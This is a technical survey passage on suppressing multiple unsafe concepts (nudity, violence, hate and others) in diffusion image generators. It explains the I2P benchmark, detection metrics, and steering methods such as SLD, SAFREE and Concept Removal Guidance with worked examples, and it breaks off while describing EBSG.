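# Suppressing several unsafe concepts at once in image generation while preserving ordinary prompts

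## How image generators are steered and what counts as a target

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known families include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Z-Image. Anyone can download the weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's behaviour, for at least some versions of each. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, which for Stable Diffusion meant more than 2.32 billion image-caption pairs from the web. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that the people who assembled that collection labelled potentially offensive material but did not remove it. A model trained this way can draw ordinary scenes, but it can also draw pornography or mutilated bodies, sometimes when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

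A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent unsafe images. Sexual content has attracted the most research, but a company that runs an image service usually wants to keep the same model from producing gore, hateful images and depictions of self-harm as well. Each unwanted concept is a target, and the target list contains every target that one safeguard must handle at once. A benign prompt asks for nothing on the list.

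### From noise to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder network shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into pixels. The system generates the latent rather than the full-size picture, which saves a great deal of computation.

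In training, a program takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noising step, and $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$.

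Generation runs the other way:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors.
2. The sampler, the program that calls the network again and again, draws a latent of pure noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in the current latent, given the step number and the prompt vectors.
4. The sampler removes part of that noise and arrives at a slightly cleaner latent.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, often around 50 times, and the decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

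Any intermediate state also yields a guess at the finished picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Some safeguards use this guess to judge what the image will show before it is finished. Timing also matters because the early steps settle the rough layout and the late steps settle the detail, so a safeguard that starts late can alter a texture but probably not the composition.

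### How the prompt enters

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector, an embedding, for each. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The noise-predicting network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at several resolutions. The text reaches it through cross-attention layers, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) locates at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Each layer computes

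$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image, one for each location in the latent. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, one of each for every token. Learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce all three, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each token. The softmax turns a location's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the location receives the average of the value vectors under those weights. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays the weights as maps. For a prompt with a bear and a bird, each word's map shows which part of the picture that word affects.

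In Stable Diffusion, a prompt's wording influences the image only through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. This makes them a natural place for erasure, which means changing the weights so that the model no longer produces a target.

### Classifier-free guidance

Conditioning of this kind tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the usual remedy. During training they replaced the condition (here, the caption) with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the sampler obtains both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

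$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ is the prediction with prompt $c$, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The step $t$ is also an input, but the formula omits it for brevity. With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $s=1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values overshoot it. Suppose one number in the noise prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $s=7.5$, a typical setting, the sampler uses $0.20 + 7.5 \times 0.10 = 0.95$. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 7.5 and Z-Image at 4. Raising the scale makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety.

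The difference in brackets is a direction. It points, for this latent at this step, from pictures in general towards pictures that fit the prompt. Nothing limits the calculation to the user's own words. With "violence" as the prompt, the difference points towards violent pictures, and the sampler can subtract it. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, write this negative guidance as

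$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \lambda\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

where $c^-$ is the unwanted phrase and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The vector along which a method pushes a generation away from a target is a safety direction, and steering is the general name for changing the generation at run time while leaving the weights as they are. A safety direction of this sort has no fixed content. It depends on what the network learned to associate with the phrase, and it shifts from step to step as the latent changes.

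### Flow-matching transformers

Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but newer models have a different design. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Stable Diffusion 3. It connects image and noise by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - z_0$, whereas the older network predicted the noise. The sampler follows the velocity backwards from noise to image. A transformer replaces the U-Net. It places patches of the latent and tokens of the prompt in one sequence and lets every element attend to every other, so the text and image representations influence each other. FLUX.1 keeps separate weights for text and image in its first blocks, then runs 38 blocks that share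 weights between them, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). It also receives the prompt a second time, as a single pooled vector that adjusts the computation inside the blocks (*SHIFT*, 2026). Z-Image, a 6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Z-Image Team, uses shared weights for text and image through nearly the whole network (*Z-Image*, 2025).

Many earlier erasure methods depend so closely on the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Zheng and colleagues could not port them directly to Z-Image and had to build approximations. The standard Z-Image needs about 100 network evaluations per picture and its Turbo version needs 8, so a steering method has far fewer chances to act in the Turbo version. The developers of FLUX.1-Dev built guidance into the network by distillation (training one model to imitate another), as *NanoFLUX* (2026) notes, so a method that relies on comparing guided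 and unguided predictions needs some adapting. Both designs start from noise and apply a small update many times, and a safeguard can intervene in the update or in the weights that produce it.

### Two demands at once

A safeguard for a target list must suppress every target on the list while leaving the images generated from benign prompts unchanged. Zheng and colleagues define a successful defence as one where prompts for a target, including reworded ones, no longer reliably produce it, and images from prompts that do not request it keep their quality "as much as possible".

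Suppressing unsafe concepts and preserving ordinary prompts are each trivial alone, and the difficulty is in doing both. A model that returns a grey rectangle for every prompt never produces nudity, and removing all safeguards avoids any safeguard-related harm to benign prompts. A result on suppression therefore means little without a result on benign prompts for the same safeguard at the same settings. Any loss of quality, accuracy or availability on benign prompts counts as collateral damage. A model has collapsed when its output is so degraded or off-topic that it no longer matches the prompt, and a collapsed image can pass as safe because it doesn't show what was requested.

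The requirement to suppress every target matters because an average can hide a failure on one of them. If a safeguard lets through 2% of images for six targets and 30% for a seventh, the average is 6%, which looks respectable even though the seventh target is barely under control.

The target of suppression is what appears in the image, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with a country's name and the word "body", and generated 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity. For Japan the figure was over 75%, a bias they trace to the training data. The prompts are ambiguous but do not ask for nudity, so little in them would have triggered a safeguard that checked only prompts.

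### The seven I2P categories

Most tests of a whole list of unsafe concepts use I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues released together with their own safeguard. It holds 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers searched a public archive of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users for some 25 keywords spread over the categories, kept up to 250 prompts for each keyword, and removed duplicates. An automatic rating of the text classed only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet unguarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time, so blocking bad words would miss most of the prompts that lead to such images.

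The seven categories differ in how much can be judged from the image alone. Nudity is visible, and a detector can locate particular body parts, although somebody still has to decide whether a bikini or an oil painting counts. Much violence is also visible, as blood, wounds or a weapon in use. Hate and harassment depend mostly on the relation between a picture and the people it concerns. A caricature may be affectionate or vicious depending on whom it shows and who circulates it, and teenagers laughing around a classmate could be bullies or friends. Illegal activity depends on facts outside the frame, since a man carrying a television out of a house may be stealing it or moving. The keywords for self-harm include eating disorders, but a person's thinness is not evidence of one. "Shocking" describes a viewer's reaction more than any content.

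Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They restrict the categories to tangible acts, say that judgements vary between cultures and over time, and point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. One prompt can also belong to several categories.

In a typical experiment, "violence" refers to the word given to the safeguard, the I2P prompts in that category, and whatever the detector flags afterwards. These three match fairly well for nudity, but there is much less reason to expect them to match for hate.

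### The usual scores

The harmful rate is the share of generated images that a detector flags as harmful. Researchers also call it the unsafe rate, the inappropriate probability or, when the prompts come from an adversary, the attack success rate. The two most common detectors are NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and the researcher chooses which parts count. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. Q16 detects a wider range of harmful content. People in the United States rated its training images from 1 for "immoral/blameworthy" to 5 for "moral/praiseworthy", and Q16 was trained to flag images with an average rating below 2.5. Those images included hardly any explicit nudity, so Schramowski and colleagues ran both detectors and counted an image as inappropriate if either one flagged it. Zheng and colleagues used Q16 for the seven categories together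 and NudeNet when sexual content was the only target.

The rates below are for models without any added safeguard.

| I2P category | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Q16 or NudeNet (2022) | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Q16 (2026) | Z-Image, Q16 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 21.2% | 19.0% |
| Harassment | 34% | 19.7% | 11.2% |
| Violence | 43% | 40.1% | 11.8% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| Sexual content | 35% | 54.5% | 4.4% |
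| Shocking images | 52% | 42.1% | 20.4% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 19.4% | 9.8% |
| Overall | 39% | 35.6% | 12.2% |

The first column comes from Schramowski and colleagues and the other two from Zheng and colleagues. Harmful rates can be compared within a study, but only loosely between studies. The two columns for Stable Diffusion 1.4 cover the same model and source of prompts, but differ by half or more in several rows. The second detector does not explain the gap for sexual content, because adding a detector can only raise the rate, and the rate with two detectors is lower. Some other part of the set-up must differ, perhaps a threshold. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used another set-up, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and measured harmful rates of 67.2% on sexual prompts and 52.8% on violent ones.

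The standard source of benign prompts is COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with human-written captions. Researchers generate images from the captions and compute two scores. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images, usually the generated ones and real photographs. A recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how much the two sets differ in the average and spread of those features, so a lower FID means the sets are more alike. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. Papers report the average over many prompts, and a higher score is better.

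FID and CLIP scores are each computed in several ways. Esser and colleagues compute FID on CLIP's features. Their CLIP scores are around 0.25, while Zheng and colleagues report 30.97 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 because they multiply by 100. The I2P paper reports a CLIP distance, for which lower is better. It gives an FID of 14.43 for the unguarded Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Zheng and colleagues give 27.18. As with harmful rates, the useful figure is the change from the unguarded model within one study.

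### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can intervene in the training data, the weights, the sampling process, the prompt, or the finished image. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual material before training, but the rate of harmful images on I2P's sexual prompts fell only from 35% to 29%. Schramowski and colleagues argued against removing all such material, since a model must have learned a concept to steer away from it. Filtering the training data is still common, and the developers of both Stable Diffusion 3 and Z-Image screened theirs for sexual or otherwise unsafe images.

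The remaining options act on an existing model. Erasure changes its weights, steering changes the sampling, and screening checks the prompt before generation or the image after it. The available options depend on who runs the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can combine all three, and it can revise a steering phrase or a filter without retraining. Once the weights are public, a user can delete the filter and the steering code, which is the main argument for erasure that Zheng and colleagues make. They leave later retraining out of their threat model, because someone who can retrain even an erased model can in principle put the target back.

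## Steering away from a whole list with one combined direction

Several research groups prefer steering to erasure, although it protects only a model whose users cannot delete the steering code.

### The case for untouched weights

In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) raise three objections to changing a model's weights: each new target needs another round of training or editing, the outcome depends on the training examples, and the altered weights may spoil unrelated images because the model uses them for every prompt. A steering method can instead check each generation for the targets and steer only if it detects one. Otherwise, the image is identical to the one the unguarded model would produce from the same starting noise.

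Steering also lets an operator change the target list immediately. Yoon and colleagues mention people with post-traumatic stress disorder who find skyscrapers or deep-sea scenes distressing. Nobody would retrain a model for one such person, but adding a word to a list takes almost no effort. In *SteerDiff*, Zhang, He and Chen (2024) also want operators to be able to define blocked concepts at run time. A written list is also easy to publish, and Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who deploys their method to state what it suppresses.

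How much preparation time steering saves depends on the method it is compared with. In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, ESD, an erasure method that retrains the model, needed about 4,500 seconds to remove nudity and changed 95% of the weights. UCE, which calculates new weights with a formula, needed about one second and changed 2%. Steering needed no preparation but took 9.8 seconds to generate each image, compared with 6.8 for ESD and UCE. Because UCE needs so little preparation, steering's main advantage over it is that it leaves the weights unchanged.

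Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and SAFREE are two examples of steering away from a whole list with one combined direction. Newer methods outperform both, but they remain the usual baselines. Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested against them, as did Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

To the two noise predictions of ordinary guidance, SLD, the method of Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third, for a text that describes what the operator does not want. It then subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ from the prompt's direction:

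$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\big)$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the user's prompt, $c_S$ is the unsafe text and $s$ is the guidance scale. The factor $\mu$ is a gate, which SLD computes separately for every number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

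$$\phi = s_S\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\big)$$

The threshold $\lambda$ decides where the gate opens, and the safety scale $s_S$ decides how far. (The 2022 paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap, and Kil and colleagues report that the code applies one.)

The number in the earlier guidance example was 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 with it and 0.95 after guidance at a scale of 7.5. If the unsafe text gives 0.32, the difference between prompt and unsafe text is −0.02, which is below the threshold $\lambda = 0.01$, so the gate opens. With $s_S = 1000$, $|\phi|$ is 20, which the cap reduces to 1, so $\gamma$ is $0.32 - 0.20 = 0.12$. The sampler then uses $0.20 + 7.5 \times (0.10 - 0.12) = 0.05$ instead of 0.95, so guidance no longer moves this number towards the prompt.

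When $\mu$ is 1, the promptless predictions inside the bracket cancel, leaving the difference between the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe text. Negative prompting, which replaces the empty prompt with the unsafe text, amplifies the same difference. This probably explains why Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD's strongest setting often changes an image about as much as a negative prompt does.

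SLD's gate is meant to open only where the prompt leads towards the unsafe text, but its condition is one-sided, so it also opens wherever the prompt's prediction lies far below the unsafe one. For almost any prompt, including benign ones, some numbers in the latent will satisfy this condition, so SLD only approximates the ideal of leaving unrelated prompts alone.

Two further controls affect timing. During a warm-up of $\delta$ steps SLD computes the safety term but does not apply it, which lets the composition form first. A momentum term then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way from step to step:

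$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big) + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\gamma_t$$

Here $t$ counts sampling steps from the start. The running average $\nu$ begins at zero and grows during the warm-up, $s_m$ sets its influence, and a larger $\beta_m$ makes it change more slowly. Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
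|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Even at the Weak setting, a difference of 0.005 between the two predictions reaches the cap, so $\mu$ behaves almost like a switch. The settings differ mainly in how many latent values they correct, how early they start and how much momentum they add. Max corrects nearly all the values from the first step.

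In Schramowski and colleagues' examples, the Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatter but leaves severe injuries. It may suppress nudity in plainly pornographic images but leave it in oil paintings. The Medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two strongest settings produce something closer to a dress.

### Seven categories in one text

The unsafe text can describe one target or many. For their tests on I2P, Schramowski and colleagues wrote a single text of 20 keywords, modelled on the content policies of commercial image services. Four keywords concern hostility between people (hate, harassment, humiliation, obscene gestures), four concern crime (theft, vandalism, drug use, illegal activity), two concern sexual content (sexual, nudity), and one concerns self-harm (suicide). The other nine cover violence and its effects (violence, brutality, cruelty, weapons,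 child abuse, harm, suffering, blood, bodily fluids).

The text encoder processes all 20 keywords as one prompt, and the network returns one prediction for it. The result is a combined direction, a single safety direction computed from the whole target list. This takes little extra computation, because SLD makes one extra prediction per step whether the text has one keyword or 20, while predicting separately for each of the seven categories would take seven. The list's length is limited because the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has room for 77 tokens. The operator also can't control the balance between targets, because the formula doesn't set how much of the combined direction comes from "suicide" and how much from the nine words about violence.

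On I2P, the combined text reduced the harmful rate in every category. The overall rate fell from 39% to 29% at Weak, 19% at Medium, 13% at Strong and 9% at Max. At Max, the rate ranged from 6% for sexual content and illegal activity to 14% for violence, and Schramowski and colleagues attribute most of the remaining harmful results to false alarms by Q16. At Strong, the same text also cut the average nudity rate in the country experiment from 35% to 9%, and the rate for Japan to 12%. These results are good evidence that one direction can act on a whole list, although collapsed images can be counted as safe in these figures.

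Schramowski and colleagues also concluded that SLD does not harm image quality. FID on COCO worsened from 14.43 to 18.76 at the Max setting, but they gave more weight to a survey in which 62–64% of judgements rated the SLD image at least as good as the original. The remaining judgements, more than a third, favoured the original.

### SAFREE

Yoon and colleagues' method works mainly on the prompt's embeddings, before they reach the image network. The operator writes several phrases for the unwanted content, and the text encoder turns each into a vector with $D$ numbers. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. All their weighted sums together make up the unsafe subspace, and the matrix

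$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

projects any vector onto it. Multiplying by $I - P_C$ does the opposite and keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to every unsafe phrase.

To find the tokens responsible, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the rest and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace:

$$d_i = \big\|(I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|$$

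If the rest of the prompt lies farther from the unsafe phrases without token $i$, that token was pulling the prompt towards them. SAFREE flags the token when $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average of the other distances. Suppose the distances for a five-token prompt are 10.0, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.4. For the last token, the others average 10.025, so the limit is about 10.13 and SAFREE flags the token. For the fourth token, the others average 10.1, so the limit is about 10.2 and the token passes.

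The method always compares a token with other tokens in the same prompt. It can therefore flag a token in a harmless prompt if one word stands out slightly, and it may flag none in a prompt whose unsafe meaning is spread evenly over many words. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts that only imply unsafe content can still get through.

SAFREE replaces each flagged embedding $p$ with

$$p_{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p$$

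and leaves the others unchanged. The first projection removes the unsafe component. The second, $P_I$, returns the result to the space spanned by the prompt's own averaged embeddings, so that the image network receives something close to ordinary input. (It can also bring back a little of what the first one removed.) When Yoon and colleagues used an empty embedding for the flagged tokens, the prompt lost coherence and image quality fell.

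The method also adjusts how long the filtered prompt stays in use. The number of steps is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

rounded to a whole number, after which the sampler returns to the original prompt. The range is narrow. If the projection leaves the embedding unchanged, the formula gives 5 steps, and if the projected embedding is at right angles to the original, it gives about 7. A last component compares the latent features under the two prompts and weakens broad, low-frequency features that the filtered prompt has amplified.

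To target more concepts, the operator adds phrases to $C$, which enlarges the subspace. Each flagged token then loses its component along every phrase, including phrases unrelated to why it was flagged. Yoon and colleagues found that COCO captions lie farther from the unsafe subspace than adversarial prompts do, but they tested this only for nudity.

In tests on nudity, SAFREE cut the attack success rate on the adversarial set MMA-Diffusion from 95.7% to 58.5%, compared with 83.7% for SLD at its Max setting. On I2P, SAFREE cut the rate from 17.8% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% for SLD at Max. SAFREE also worked on Stable Diffusion 3 without changes to the model, reducing unsafe output by an average of 47% across four adversarial sets.

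### What more strength costs

Kil and colleagues measured both methods again on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the target. A vision-language model sorted the images into four classes, and the safety rate is the share it judged safe or partly revealing, which includes swimwear. Images without a person are classed as off-topic and don't count as safe, so a method can't raise its score by destroying the picture. The table gives results for two adversarial sets, MMA-Diffusion with 1,000 prompts and UnlearnDiff with 142, and for benign COCO prompts. FID here measures the distance from the unguarded model's images.

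| Safeguard | Safety rate, MMA-Diffusion | Safety rate, UnlearnDiff | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 64.1% | – | 0.268 |
| SLD Weak | 26.4% | 66.2% | 11.09 | 0.264 |
| SLD Medium | 32.4% | 78.9% | 12.26 | 0.260 |
| SLD Strong | 41.9% | 87.3% | 14.56 | 0.252 |
| SLD Max | 49.0% | 87.3% | 18.46 | 0.244 |
| SAFREE | 75.4% | 87.3% | 8.96 | 0.264 |

Each step from Weak to Max makes SLD safer on MMA-Diffusion but reduces its fidelity on COCO. Even Max fails on half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Weak and Medium do worse on those prompts than no safeguard at all. The choice of grader doesn't explain this, because NudeNet also flagged more images with Weak (94.0%) than without it (87.1%).

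SAFREE suppresses more unsafe content than any SLD setting on MMA-Diffusion, and in these measurements it also disturbs ordinary images less. The second advantage is less certain, because Yoon and colleagues measured a worse FID for SAFREE, their own method (36.35), than for SLD at Medium (31.47).

### Why one strength does not fit every prompt

The cap on $\mu$ limits each correction, apart from momentum, to the size of the unsafe text's own direction, but the effects of prompts vary far more in size. Suppose the unsafe text would lower a number by 0.12, compared with no prompt. A detailed request for explicit content might lower it by 0.60, so 0.48 remains after the correction and the image is still largely what the user asked for. A request for a beach scene might lower the same number by 0.15, so the same correction leaves 0.03 and removes four-fifths of the prompt's guidance at that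 point.

The problem appears on both adversarial sets. On UnlearnDiff, Strong already reaches 87.3%, and Max only adds damage to COCO images. On MMA-Diffusion, both Strong and Max are far too weak. Removing the cap helps only up to a point. When Kil and colleagues tried this on 60 sexual prompts from I2P, the safety rates of the four variants peaked at 80–88%, at scales between 50 and 100. At a scale of 500, between 33% and 85% of the images were off-topic.

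Kil and colleagues, who propose a more selective method of their own, attribute the problem to using a single text for the whole list. They say the text describes so many different things that a mild push along its direction misses the unsafe content, while a hard push removes harmless features too. Xiang and colleagues found that merging categories can also weaken the direction itself. Zhang and colleagues report a related limitation in SteerDiff, which applies one learned transformation at a fixed strength to every phrase it flags, so an operator cannot use it to reduce violence and leave nudity alone.

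Different targets also need different strengths. Kil and colleagues ran SLD at Max against individual I2P categories, with 60 prompts for each. With self-harm as the target, 87% of the images were off-topic, compared with 2% for the unguarded model. With shocking images as the target, none were off-topic, but 73% were still fully shocking. Self-harm would need a lower strength and shocking images a higher one, so a single setting would not suit both.

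## Steering only when and where a target appears

Because no single steering strength suits every prompt, several research groups hold that conditional steering best protects benign prompts. Their methods check for signs of a target as the image forms and steer only if they find them, sometimes only in the affected part of the image. SLD's gate and SAFREE's token filter are rougher versions of this idea.

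### Estimating how much of a target is present

Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), the method of Choi and colleagues, pushes in the same direction as ordinary negative guidance but recalculates the strength at every step. The calculation uses three noise predictions: $\epsilon_c$ for the user's prompt, $\epsilon_-$ for the unwanted phrase and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for no prompt at all. It compares two squared distances:

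$$E = \|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing\|^2 - \|\epsilon_c - \epsilon_-\|^2$$

$E$ is large when the prompt has moved the prediction far from pictures in general and left it close to pictures of the target. Choi and colleagues derive this from a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the image becomes given the unwanted phrase. The image generator can therefore detect the target without a separately trained classifier. On images from two adversarial sets, the estimate rose and fell with NudeNet's scores.

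Multiplying out the squares gives

$$E = 2\,\epsilon_c \cdot \Delta + b, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_- - \epsilon_\varnothing$$

where $b$ does not depend on the prompt. The full presence score $P$ combines the current step with the earlier ones:

$$P = \frac{k}{2}\,E_{\text{now}} + \text{a weighted average of } E \text{ over the steps already taken}$$

The first term is a look-ahead, based on the current prediction's implied guess at the finished picture, and $k$ sets its weight. Lowering $k$ from the standard 16 to 2, with the threshold scaled to match, raised the share of MMA-Diffusion images that were harmful from 16.4% to 39.0%.

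### The smallest correction that meets a threshold

The operator chooses a threshold $\tau$, the amount of the target to tolerate. If $P$ is at or below $\tau$, the sampler uses the ordinary prediction. Otherwise CRG looks for the prediction closest to $\epsilon_c$ whose score is no higher than $\tau$. Since $E$ is linear in the prediction, the acceptable predictions form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The closest acceptable point lies straight across that boundary, so the solution is a projection:

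$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_c - \omega\,\Delta, \qquad \omega = \frac{P-\tau}{k\,\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Suppose a prediction has only two numbers. Let $\epsilon_\varnothing$ be (0, 0), $\epsilon_-$ be (1, 0) and $\epsilon_c$ be (0.8, 0.6). The squared distances from $\epsilon_c$ to $\epsilon_\varnothing$ and $\epsilon_-$ are 1.0 and 0.4, so $E$ is 0.6. With $k=2$ and no earlier steps, $P$ is also 0.6. If $\tau$ is 0.2, the excess is 0.4, $\omega$ is 0.2 and the corrected prediction is (0.6, 0.6), which has a score of 0.2, equal to $\tau$. The second number, which is unrelated to the target, stays the same. A more explicit prompt would produce a larger excess and, without a cap like SLD's, a larger correction.

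In practice, Choi and colleagues use a correction larger than the minimum. They multiply $\omega$ by 1.8 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which would turn (0.8, 0.6) into (0.44, 0.6). With a multiplier of 1.4, the harmful rate on MMA-Diffusion was 41.7%, so the exact projection would probably be too weak.

The next table shows the effect of the threshold when nudity is the target. FID is again measured against the unguarded model's images. "Fixed strength" is negative guidance with the same unwanted phrase and no gate.

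| Safeguard | Harmful rate, MMA-Diffusion | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | – | 31.10 |
| Fixed strength | 45.3% | 51.74 | 30.49 |
| CRG, $\tau = 0$ | 7.9% | 52.05 | 30.42 |
| CRG, $\tau = 15$ | 13.4% | 42.48 | 30.67 |
| CRG, $\tau = 30$ | 16.4% | 36.05 | 30.85 |
| CRG, $\tau = 45$ | 21.4% | 31.16 | 30.99 |

The comparison with fixed-strength steering is the best evidence here for conditional steering, because both methods steer in the same direction. At $\tau=0$, CRG disturbs benign images about as much as fixed-strength steering does and lets through roughly a sixth as many harmful ones. At higher thresholds, CRG disturbs benign images less than fixed-strength steering and still lets through fewer harmful ones.

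Choi and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that a sufficiently high threshold keeps the correction from acting on benign prompts. At $\tau=30$, raising the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.2 worsened FID on COCO from 32.47 to 40.43. The multiplier has no effect while the gate is closed, so the gate must be opening on some benign prompts.

CRG also suppressed violence less completely than nudity. On three adversarial sets for violence, it cut the rate of harmful images from 96–99% to 25–30%, compared with 63–76% under fixed-strength guidance.

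### Two targets whose directions oppose each other

For two targets, Choi and colleagues compute two presence scores and project twice, once for each target. The second projection can undo part of the first. Suppose the safety directions $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so their inner product is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. A correction of size $c$ along $s_2$ then also moves the prediction by $-0.5c$ along $s_1$, which undoes that much of the first correction.

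Now suppose each target requires a movement of 1 along its own safety direction:

| | Progress along $s_1$ | Progress along $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After correcting the first target by 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| After correcting the second target by 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second target receives its full correction, while the first is left with only a quarter of its own. Reversing the order leaves the second target with 0.25 instead. Making both corrections 1.8 times as large as the projection requires lowers the first target's share further, to 0.09, because the enlarged second correction removes nearly all of the enlarged first one.

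Moving 2 along each direction would satisfy both targets, since each movement would reduce the other's effect by 1. Alternating between the two projections would converge on that solution, cutting the shortfall to a quarter of its previous size each round. A single pass isn't guaranteed to satisfy both targets. At 90 degrees, the order doesn't matter because neither correction affects the other. Below 90 degrees, each correction helps the other target.

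Choi and colleagues did not measure the angles between real targets or compare the two orders. When they suppressed nudity and violence together, the harmful rate on MMA-Diffusion was 20.5%, compared with 16.4% for nudity alone. Violence fell slightly further than when it was suppressed alone, and quality on benign prompts dropped moderately. These two directions probably don't oppose each other strongly, but this is little evidence about other pairs.

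### When, where and how

Kil and colleagues avoid stacking corrections by dividing the image among the targets. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), uses an editable pack of examples for each target. The operator splits the target into visually distinct families. For violence, these are blood, weapons, fighting and scenes of severe distress. Each family contains short harmful phrases, safe substitutes and a few example images. For example, "naked body" is paired with "clothed body", and "knife attack" with "handshake".

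EBSG then makes three decisions during generation.

**When to steer.** An alignment score compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of the target:

$$\text{alignment} = \cos\big(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing,\; \epsilon_h - \epsilon_\varnothing\big)$$

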